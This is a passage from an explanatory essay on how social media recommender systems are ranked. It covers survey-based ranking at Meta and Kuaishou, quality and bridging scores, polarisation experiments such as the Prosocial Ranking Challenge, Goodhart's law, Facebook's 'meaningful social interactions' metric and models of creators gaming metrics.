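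But a subscription service profits from whatever stops people from cancelling, which need not be satisfaction. If 3 per cent of those who watch for 20 hours cancel each month, each brings in $300 on average before leaving ($9.00 ÷ 0.03). Someone who watches for two hours and regularly checks whether the service is worth the price might have a 20 per cent chance of cancelling each month and bring in about $50. If that person forgets about the payment, and the chance of cancelling falls to 3 per cent, the total rises to $330, which is more than the service earns from someone who enjoys it and watches for 20 hours. Gyms can profit in the same way from members who never come.

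Subscription services still have an incentive to keep people watching, because subscribers who watch a lot may be less likely to cancel and an hour of video costs little to deliver. Anwar and colleagues also cite Reed Hastings, who described sleep as one of Netflix's competitors when he was its chief executive and the company relied on subscriptions.

Charging a fee would not get the student out of her trap either. If the app cost her the equivalent of 5, using it would leave her 15 worse off than if it didn't exist. She would still pay, because leaving on her own would make her 60 worse off.

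## Ranking by surveys, quality and agreement across groups

If people stay with a service that makes them worse off, the fear of losing them won't make a platform improve its feed. The platform can still choose to rank by something other than engagement. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues found that large companies that had done this commonly followed three steps. Staff first identify a concept, such as clickbait. They then turn it into labels, usually by having people mark examples and training software to mark the rest. Finally, they adjust the recommender so that the labelled items become rarer or more common. They can do this by training the ranking software on the labels, favouring product changes that improve measures based on them, or moving labelled items up or down in the live feed.

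YouTube has gone through this process more than once. It added watch time to clicks in 2012, and by 2019, Cunningham and colleagues report, it was also asking some viewers what they thought of a video, training a neural network to predict how everyone else would answer, and using the predictions to rank videos. YouTube already recorded watch time, but it had to collect survey answers from viewers as labels to train the network.

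Stray and colleagues' main criticism is that companies react to problems one at a time, often after the problems have spread, and a new set of labels can take months or years to build. Staff are also most likely to notice problems that affect people like themselves. A fix may also cause another problem that is harder to measure, as when optimizing for time spent instead of clicks reduces clickbait but increases addiction.

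The labels may also fail to capture the concept they are meant to measure. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it intended as a proxy for well-being. According to leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5 per cent. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

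### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

Facebook Reels, Meta's feed of short videos, has one of the best-documented survey systems now in use, which Meta described in January 2026. Each day, Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks the user about the video they have just seen, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The user answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Random selection matters because a small group of keen users produces most likes and comments, and a platform that learned only from those would learn mainly about that group. Some people are still less likely to answer than others, so Meta weights the answers to compensate.

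The wording of the question affects how useful the answers are. Staff at the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues said it is hard to get people to choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has therefore used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", on which four of the five options are favourable.

Meta next reduces each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's own predictions, such as how likely the user is to like the video. The small model can therefore learn which combinations of behaviour go with a good match, and use them to make predictions for the vast majority of users, who haven't been surveyed.

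Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used before. It reports the results as percentages, which are consistent with about 390 good matches in every 1,000 test videos:

| For every 1,000 videos | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos it labels a good match | about 370 | about 410 |
| Labelled videos that really are good matches | about 180 | about 260 |
| Videos it labels correctly, either way | 595 | 715 |

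The old rule was right slightly less often than labeling every video a bad match, which would have been right about 610 times. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it labels good matches are bad ones.

The last step is to add the prediction to the ranking formula:

score = engagement score + w × probability of a good match

Suppose a popular prank video has an engagement score of 0.60 and a 30 per cent chance of matching a user's interests, while a video about repairing old clocks has a score of 0.50 and a 70 per cent chance. The clock video ranks first if w is above 0.25, because its lead of 0.4 in predicted interest, multiplied by w, then exceeds its deficit of 0.1 in engagement. With a smaller w, the survey predictions change the order only of videos whose engagement scores were already close. Meta describes the boost it gives to promising videos as modest.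 It also uses the predictions earlier, when the system gathers candidates, since the ranking weight can't help a video that was never a candidate.

In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34 per cent. Meta says that retention also improved but gives no figure. However, in *Retentive Relevance*, answers to a nearly identical question had barely helped to predict who would return the next day. Better ratings are to be expected from a system trained to raise them. The increase in engagement is more informative because it suggests that Meta's earlier ranking had been missing videos that people wanted.

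The Chinese video company Kuaishou has reported similar gains. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" once the user has watched seven seconds or half of it. The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those who see it respond, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. If a single model were trained on clicks, viewing times and survey answers together, the answers would have too little influence.

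Kuaishou's solution is to reserve a small part of the model for the survey. Only the answers can change this part, though the main ranking model can read what it has learned. It learns from pairs of videos, one that satisfied a user and one that didn't, by trying to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁ is the score of the satisfying video, s₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The penalty is 0.13 if the satisfying video scores 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Another rule then pushes the main model towards the same preferences.

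Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its service. The measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 per cent in one and 0.5 per cent in the other, watch time rose by about half a per cent in both, and a measure of retention rose by 0.04 per cent. A week is short, given how long some of the effects at Facebook and YouTube took to appear. Still, these results and Meta's begin to provide public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Clear public evidence of this was lacking in 2024, although five of the seven platforms at Cunningham's workshop were using such surveys.

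The survey question determines what these systems improve. The late-night viewer could truthfully tell Meta that every clip matches her interests and tell Kuaishou that she is satisfied with each one, but still wish at 7 a.m. that she had stopped at midnight.

### Quality scores

A survey model predicts what a particular person will say about an item, while a quality score is the same for every user. Quality scores can come from paid raters, software trained on their ratings, or simple rules. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and YouTube predicts whether a video is authoritative or sensational. Facebook has looked at how much traffic a website attracts on its own, because a site that depends on Facebook for its readers may be exploiting the ranking.

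Many of the staff at the workshop had found that content with higher predicted engagement tends to be of lower quality, especially in politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The following year, a Facebook analysis found that foreigners, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already done well. When Facebook began publishing lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links, an outside group found that 60 to 80 per cent failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was unoriginal.

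However, lists of popular posts can exaggerate the conflict between quality and engagement. If a feed ranks by both, a poor post has to be very engaging to appear, while a good one can appear without being engaging. Quality and engagement will then seem opposed among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among posts as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the relationship hard to measure, though workshop participants felt they often had enough evidence of a real conflict.

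Platforms have responded by changing the formula for the topics where the conflict is worst. In 2020, Facebook tried ranking political content by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey as well as predicted engagement, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent over 15 days. In 2021, it stopped ranking political posts higher when it expected people to comment on or share them. YouTube has adjusted its system to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 per cent of users who see the most of it, instead of lowering the average for everyone. This can protect a vulnerable minority, such as people with eating disorders.

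Unlike a survey model, a quality score can override what a user wants. If software rates hostile political posts as low quality, a user who enjoys them will see fewer, however often he says he likes them. The company has then decided what counts as a good post, and its users will disagree about that when the subject is politics.

### Agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking tries to avoid this difficulty by leaving the judgement to users who normally disagree. It favours items that both sides approve of. One simple rule scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less:

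bridging score = the lower of (approval among Democrats, approval among Republicans)

Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans each see three posts:

| Post | Liked by Democrats | Liked by Republicans | Total likes | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a Republican senator | 70 | 4 | 74 | 4 |
| Joke about a Democratic governor | 3 | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| How a town reopened its hospital | 30 | 28 | 58 | 28 |

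The joke about the senator has the most likes and the hospital story has the fewest, but the bridging rule ranks the hospital story first by a wide margin. To reach the top of this feed, a politician or journalist would have to write something the other side could accept.

Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, works on a similar principle. It gives priority to notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Twitter's researchers found that such notes scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality, with less bullying and more respectful language.

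But agreement across groups doesn't show that a post is true or important. A well-documented report of corruption in one party may get little approval from that party's supporters, and the lower-score rule would then rank it low. A pleasant falsehood that offends nobody would rank high. The platform also has to decide which division to bridge. A feed that reconciles Democrats and Republicans may do nothing to reconcile people who disagree about religion or race.

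### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of such ideas outside the companies is the one that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report. They built a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, and paid Americans to install it on their computers. The final sample consisted of 9,386 people who kept it for at least a week. Researchers assigned each person at random to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which ran on all three platforms. The experiment lasted six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and so covered the presidential election. The five rankers were:

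- *Uprank Bridging*, which moved up posts and comments that software rated as curious, compassionate, respectful, well reasoned, personal or expressing common ground.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which did the same and also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes*, which replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
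- *Diverse Approval*, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to find valuable, using the lower-score rule.
- *Add News*, which inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

Only Diverse Approval ranks by agreement across groups, and it relies on a language model's estimates of that agreement, which the researchers did not systematically validate. Despite their names, the first two rankers use quality scores, since they rate the text of a post without measuring who approves of it. A score's label can also be misleading, and the team dropped a planned nuance score after finding that it mostly picked out long comments.

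The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation, which measures how much better people feel about their own party's supporters than about the other side's. The experience index combines questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection on the platforms, learned something useful, been upset, or seen content that was bad for the world. The table gives both indices in standard deviations and time in minutes a day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

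| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
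| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The fall in polarisation is real but small. A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the group past about one more person in every hundred. Part of it was a narrowing of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings for the two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap has been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so this would undo about two and a half years of the increase. On its own, the 1.5-degree change is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and it seems to have come as much from people cooling towards their own party as from warming towards the other. The researchers had also registered ten outcomes in advance, so one modest success is weaker evidence. However, all five rankers moved the index in the same direction, which supports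 the result.

People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, and notes that the team had no real chance to test the rankers on users first. None of the rankers had a significant effect on well-being, empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Add News reduced polarisation the most, although it didn't increase knowledge of the news as it was designed to. General trust in other people rose slightly.

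The lack of an effect on well-being is unsurprising, because Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking rarely shift such broad measures by more than 0.05 standard deviations. One platform told their workshop that narrow aims work better. For example, a company can reduce the number of strangers who contact teenagers, but it struggles to make teenagers happier in general.

The paper's subtitle describes less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which fits the results for X better than those for Facebook or Reddit. Participants spent about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, so a loss of 0.37 minutes is nearly 7 per cent. Over the three platforms together, the reported loss was 0.19 minutes a day, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level. The total number of likes, shares and similar actions didn't change significantly either. "Without much loss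 overall" would be accurate, but Facebook's owner earns nothing from extra time on X.

Even the overall figures for time may not describe all five rankers. They nearly match the paper's figures for the first two rankers combined, even though Diverse Approval sharply reduced time on X. This is probably because the other three rankers started about a month later. The statistical model compares people on the same schedule, and the control group's schedule matches that of the first two. A simple average of the five rankers gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes on X and losses of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

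The core team chose those first two rankers itself, whereas the other three won a competition judged by outside experts. Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes software for detecting online abuse, partly funded the first two, which use its software. Several foundations and other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Project Liberty, helped to pay for the experiment as a whole. Jigsaw therefore helped to fund the ranker with the best combination of results, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", and Jigsaw staff are among the paper's authors. The researchers registered their plans for the experiment before it started, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the findings afterwards.

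### Two other reranking trials

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostility towards political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in November 2025) tested the effects of ranking such content lower or higher for 1,256 users of X over ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise, and marked those that expressed at least four.

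The early version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that marked posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. After three days without any change, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group, which then saw 91 per cent fewer of them than its control group. A week later, the group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of the marked posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. While scrolling, the first group also reported 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

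This is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about opponents, since adding them and removing them had opposite effects. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any change, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The 2.1-degree change is not quite comparable with the Challenge's 1.5, because Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge measured the difference in warmth towards the two parties.

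The two experiments found different effects on engagement with X. The early version of Piccardi's paper found no significant effect, but The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. According to ScienceBlog, they responded to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. The Challenge's closest equivalent, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", raised time on X by about half a minute a day. It also promoted constructive posts, ran for months and, unlike Piccardi's experiment, did not require participants to have political feeds. Any of these differences might explain the discrepancy, so it is too early to say that X could reduce hostility without losing engagement.

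The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment that compared bridging with other rules under tighter control. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their views on the topics, read feeds of three posts each, and gave their views again. The researchers assigned them to one of five kinds of feed: random posts, the posts with the most votes of any kind, posts their own political side had approved, posts both sides had approved, or posts likely to make the group's factual judgements more accurate.

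The feed of posts approved by the reader's own side, which resembles personalised ranking on Facebook or X, left people more polarised and less accurate than any other feed. The bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer on some topics. The feed designed for accuracy improved factual judgements compared with random posts and ranking by engagement. Bridging and accuracy are therefore separate aims, and a platform that wants both may have to rank for both.

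Readers nevertheless rated the personalised feed as more "insightful". A platform that ranked by predicted answers to "Was this insightful?" could have promoted the feed that misled people most. Participants saw only three posts and could not close the app, so the experiment can't show how large these effects would be over months of daily use.

### What each change costs the platform

Survey-based ranking has the strongest case for helping users without hurting the business, because Meta and Kuaishou both report that it increased user satisfaction and engagement. Both companies had been ranking by poor guesses about what people wanted, and better guesses helped them as well as their users. However, some platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that not all of their survey models were associated with better retention. The published successes therefore show that ranking by some survey questions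 can be profitable, but they don't show that this is true of every question users would choose.

A similar search may succeed in news. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, adjusted recommendations for the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet towards a chosen mix of topics. Their method multiplies an article's probability by the ratio of its topic's target share to its current share. If sport has 30 per cent of recommendations and the editors want 15, the method halves each sports article's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to total 100 per cent. The system predicted clicks better when adjusted towards the mix that editors already offered readers, and worse when adjusted towards equal shares for all topics. The test used past records, so it doesn't show how readers would respond, but it suggests that a publisher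 can follow some editorial aims without making click predictions less accurate, though not others.

Demoting clickbait and tabloid videos falls in between, since Facebook's and YouTube's long experiments suggest that it pays for itself if managers can wait.

Reducing hostility on Facebook looks more expensive. The two rankers that significantly lowered polarisation each cut time spent there by about 7 per cent, at least on computers. If Meta showed 1 per cent fewer advertisements at unchanged prices, it would lose about $630 million a quarter, based on its advertising revenue of $63 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The loss from such a ranker could be smaller if creators adapted to it, or if the effect on phones were weaker. The Challenge's team argues that platforms aren't necessarily on the "Pareto frontier" between business and society, where one can gain only if the other loses.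 Their results for X give this some support, but those for Facebook suggest that Meta is closer to the frontier and would have to give something up.

Users might not ask Meta to make that sacrifice. In the Challenge, lower polarisation did not measurably improve their well-being, and Add News made their time on the platforms slightly less pleasant. Most of the benefit would go to society at large, including people who never open the app. A company that pursues profit has little reason to provide that benefit, and even one that cared only about its own users might decline to. The Copenhagen researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary where a better ranking threatens the business model.

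## Why a better metric may not be enough

Even a company willing to pay for a better feed has to choose something to measure. The measurements may be too crude to show whether users are better off, and using them to rank content may weaken their link with what users want. Creators and users will also adapt to the new metric, and the company may drop it if it costs too much.

### What a survey can detect

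Few users answer surveys, so a platform that ranks by survey answers is mostly ranking by a model's predictions of them. One platform told the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. If both follow bell curves, a user shown two random posts will prefer the one with the higher prediction 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some models do better, and a small advantage adds up over a long feed. But several platforms found that the same model worked better for some topics and users than for others, so a model that does reasonably well on average can still be bad at predicting what some users want.

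The answers also depend on the question. Platform staff at the workshop had often seen people answer differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others, or whether they liked a post than whether it was "good for the world". Survey researchers have long used indirect questions to avoid some reporting biases, but the answers to those questions also measure something different. The man who enjoys hostile posts might say that he likes one and that it is bad for the world. A model trained on the first answer would rank the post higher and a model trained on the second would rank it lower, even though both predicted his answers correctly.

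A platform could instead ask users how they are in general, and compare people who have a new ranking with people who don't. Unfortunately, changes in ranking typically move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. If d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, the number of people who must answer in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

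The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

| Effect on well-being (SD) | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

If only 2 per cent of people reply, testing for an effect of 0.05 requires asking over 300,000 people in each group. The largest platforms can do that for a few important changes, but not for thousands of experiments a year. An internal Facebook document described measures of users' feelings about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

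A test that finds no effect is weak evidence that a change is harmless. If a change lowered everyone's well-being by 0.02 standard deviations, an experiment with 6,300 answers in each group would miss it four times out of five. Yet on a service with three billion users, that change would push about 6 million more people below the level that used to mark the worst-off 5 per cent, raising the share below it to 5.2 per cent.

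Harm can also be concentrated in a small group of users. If a change lowers the well-being of 2 per cent of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations. A platform can look for such a group, but it has to know which groups to check. Some platforms at the workshop often saw large differences by age, country or frequency of use, while others thought that most changes affected groups about equally.

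When publishers respond to a new ranking by writing angrier posts, people in the comparison group see those posts too. The two groups can then report the same well-being even if everyone is worse off than before, and a larger sample won't reveal the harm.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A metric that predicts users' interests well today may stop doing so once a platform ranks by it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. A metric can also omit something that matters, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

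The mildest form of Goodhart's law is *regressional*. Any inexact metric is partly noise, so the highest scores tend to be too high. The best of 500 posts will typically score about 3 SD above average, but if scores have a correlation of 0.2 with users' real answers, that post's expected value to the user is only 0.6 SD above average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this gap as unavoidable. The gap is disappointing but not harmful, since the post is still probably better than one chosen at random.

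In the *extremal* form, the highest scores belong to an unusual kind of item. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 posts have scores equal to their value to users, spread evenly from 0 to 10, while the other ten are bait with a score of 20 and a value of −5. The average value of all the posts is 4.9. If a platform shows only the 100 highest-scoring posts, the average value of what it shows rises to 8.1, but it falls to 2.5 if the platform shows only the top 20, and to −5 if it shows only the top 10. Facebook found signs of this in 2020. Users were less likely to call a post "good for the world", and more likely to call it bad for the world, if it had very high reach, especially if it was in the top 1 or 2 per cent by reach.

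El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether more optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how common such extreme errors are. They call the useless case "weak" and the harmful case "strong", and show that errors with long tails, meaning rare but very large ones, favour the strong case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes such results as depending on how thick the tail of the error is relative to that of the goal. A metric may therefore be safe for jokes, where few posts score far above what they deserve, but dangerous for politics, where more do.

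*Causal* failures occur when the platform raises the metric without advancing the goal. Close friends comment on each other's posts, and having close friends makes people happier, so comments and happiness are correlated. But a platform can also increase comments by showing people arguments between strangers, which doesn't strengthen their friendships.

A failure is *adversarial* when other people act on the metric to serve their own aims. A creator who learns that the metric includes comments may end every video with a pointless question. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras.

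### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook ran into several of these problems when it tried to make its feed better for people. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) noted that people's health and happiness rely heavily on the strength of their relationships. The following month, Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would favour posts that led to conversation. It would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends, such as requests for advice, and show fewer videos and other posts from publishers. Facebook would not count posts that goaded people into commenting as meaningful, and would continue to demote them.

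Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought the time would be more valuable and that this would help the business in the long run. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report a less public motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee said in an internal training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". The argument that long-run profit serves users rests on the same premise. The company put its plan together quickly in December 2017, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

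The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the angry face, like any other emoji reaction, counted five times as much as a like.

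Before any multipliers, a photo of a new baby with 200 likes, 20 hearts and 5 long comments would earn 450 points (200 + 100 + 150). A provocative post with 20 likes, 40 angry faces and 30 long comments would earn 1,120 (20 + 200 + 900).

The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more daily users. One memo reported that content shared by close connections was more trustworthy and that people found it more meaningful. But Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage, and that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

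That autumn, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook. He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The company's posts about animals and self-care were struggling, and his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

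These witnesses had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer not to take responsibility for its own harsh tone. But they reported the same thing from several countries, and Facebook's own data scientists took their reports seriously. Outside data were also consistent with these reports. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) described figures from the tracking company NewsWhip, which showed that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing better and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

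Facebook replied that the goal of MSI was "in the name" and that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The change surely was not the source of those divisions, but the claim in the documents was narrower, that it rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), writing as vice president of global affairs, said the newspaper's whole series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed false motives to the company.

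Facebook also tested whether the change improved well-being, its stated purpose. The survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with MSI and the holdout group. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD, so it is strong evidence that MSI did little for the average user's well-being compared with the old ranking. Interactions rose without a measurable gain in well-being, as one would expect from a causal failure.

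The survey is much weaker evidence that the change did no harm, because the holdout group saw posts from the same publishers and parties, who were by then writing for the new metric. Surveys that Facebook repeated over the summer of 2018 could in principle detect the effect of this shift, because they tracked opinion over time, and they found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. But opinion could also have fallen for other reasons that year, and the holdout test had shown a slight rise in the share of very satisfied users. Together, the surveys don't show how much of the decline was due to MSI.

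### Creators who work for the metric

Peretti's complaint suggests that creators must choose between good work and bait. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, argue that they will usually combine the two. In their model, each creator makes one post and decides how much quality, q, and how many tricks, g, to put into it. Tricks are things like sensational headlines, which attract engagement but annoy the user. The simplest example has three equations:

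engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

user's utility = q − g/t + α

Here γ, which is below 1, is the effort that tricks take relative to quality, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of a post made with no effort. The platform shows the post with the most engagement, excluding any with negative utility, which the user would skip. The creator of the post shown gains 1 and the others gain nothing.

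Because tricks increase engagement with less effort than quality does, creators add them until any more would make the user leave. After that, they can add more tricks only if they also improve quality, so the highest-quality posts also contain the most tricks.

Suppose that there are two creators, tricks are free (γ = 0), and t and α are both 1. On average, the user then sees:

| The platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's utility |
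|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality, but the tricks cancel the whole benefit. The user would be better off with random posts that took no work to make. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is better whenever all users are alike and α is positive. When users differ in their tolerance, either engagement ranking or random choice can be better.

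Making tricks harder can lower the quality of posts. In this example, average quality falls from 0.67 when tricks take no effort to 0.14 when they take half as much effort as quality (γ = 0.5), and creators spend more of their effort on tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game them. But the user's utility here is 0.08 when tricks take effort and 0 when they take none, so users would not benefit from the better posts.

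Ranking for engagement can leave the company with less engagement than ranking by quality would. This can happen when users differ enough in their tolerance, because each creator then concentrates on one type of user, competes less hard for the rest and puts in less effort. It doesn't happen if users are all alike.

Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between tricks and quality using the Twitter survey data that Milli's team had collected. They measured tricks by a tweet's anger and quality by its number of likes. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked timeline and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the link because likes are a form of engagement, so angry tweets would get more of them even if anger had nothing to do with quality.

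The model may also overestimate how readily users leave. In the model, they leave as soon as a post isn't worth their time, which limits creators' use of tricks. People who stay out of habit or because of their friends could get a feed that leaves them worse off than having no feed at all. And no platform can observe quality directly. It would have to rank by a proxy, such as predicted survey answers, and creators would learn tricks for that too.

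Users also respond to metrics. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on Twitter users who reported or hid posts to help their own account or cause. If enough people report an opponent's posts, a system that treats reports as a sign of low quality will demote those posts. Some platforms therefore limit how much such signals count, or give less weight to users who seem to be acting together.

### When the best match drives a creator out

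Even a metric with no errors can fail when creators adapt. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes a hypothetical recommender with exact estimates of how much each user would value each creator's work. It serves eight users and two creators, say a cook and a chess player, and five of the users prefer the cook while three prefer the chess player. A creator who attracts fewer than four viewers in a period gives up.

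If the system shows everyone their favourite, the chess player gets three viewers and leaves. From then on, the three chess fans have to watch cooking. But one of the cook's viewers likes chess almost as much as cooking. The system could keep both creators by showing that person chess, which would give each creator four viewers.

Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, give figures for a similar case with six users and three creators, each of whom needs two viewers. Two of the users are nearly indifferent between their first and second choices, which they value at, for example, 1.1 and 0.9. The total value to users in each period is then:

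| What the system shows | First period | Every later period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's first choice | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Second choices for the two nearly indifferent users | 9.8 | 9.8 |

If the platform shows people their first choices, it loses one creator. That creator's only viewer valued the work at 2 and gets no value from the work that remains. If the platform instead shows two people their second choice, each of them gets 0.2 less value per period, but the total value across all viewers is higher by the end of the second period.

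However, those two people never get their 0.2 back, and the other feed was better by their own standards. In another example from Mladenov and colleagues, the feed with the highest total is only slightly better overall, but one user loses much more. A platform therefore has to decide whose losses are acceptable. Boutilier and colleagues stress that their mathematics can make this choice explicit but can't determine which choice is right.

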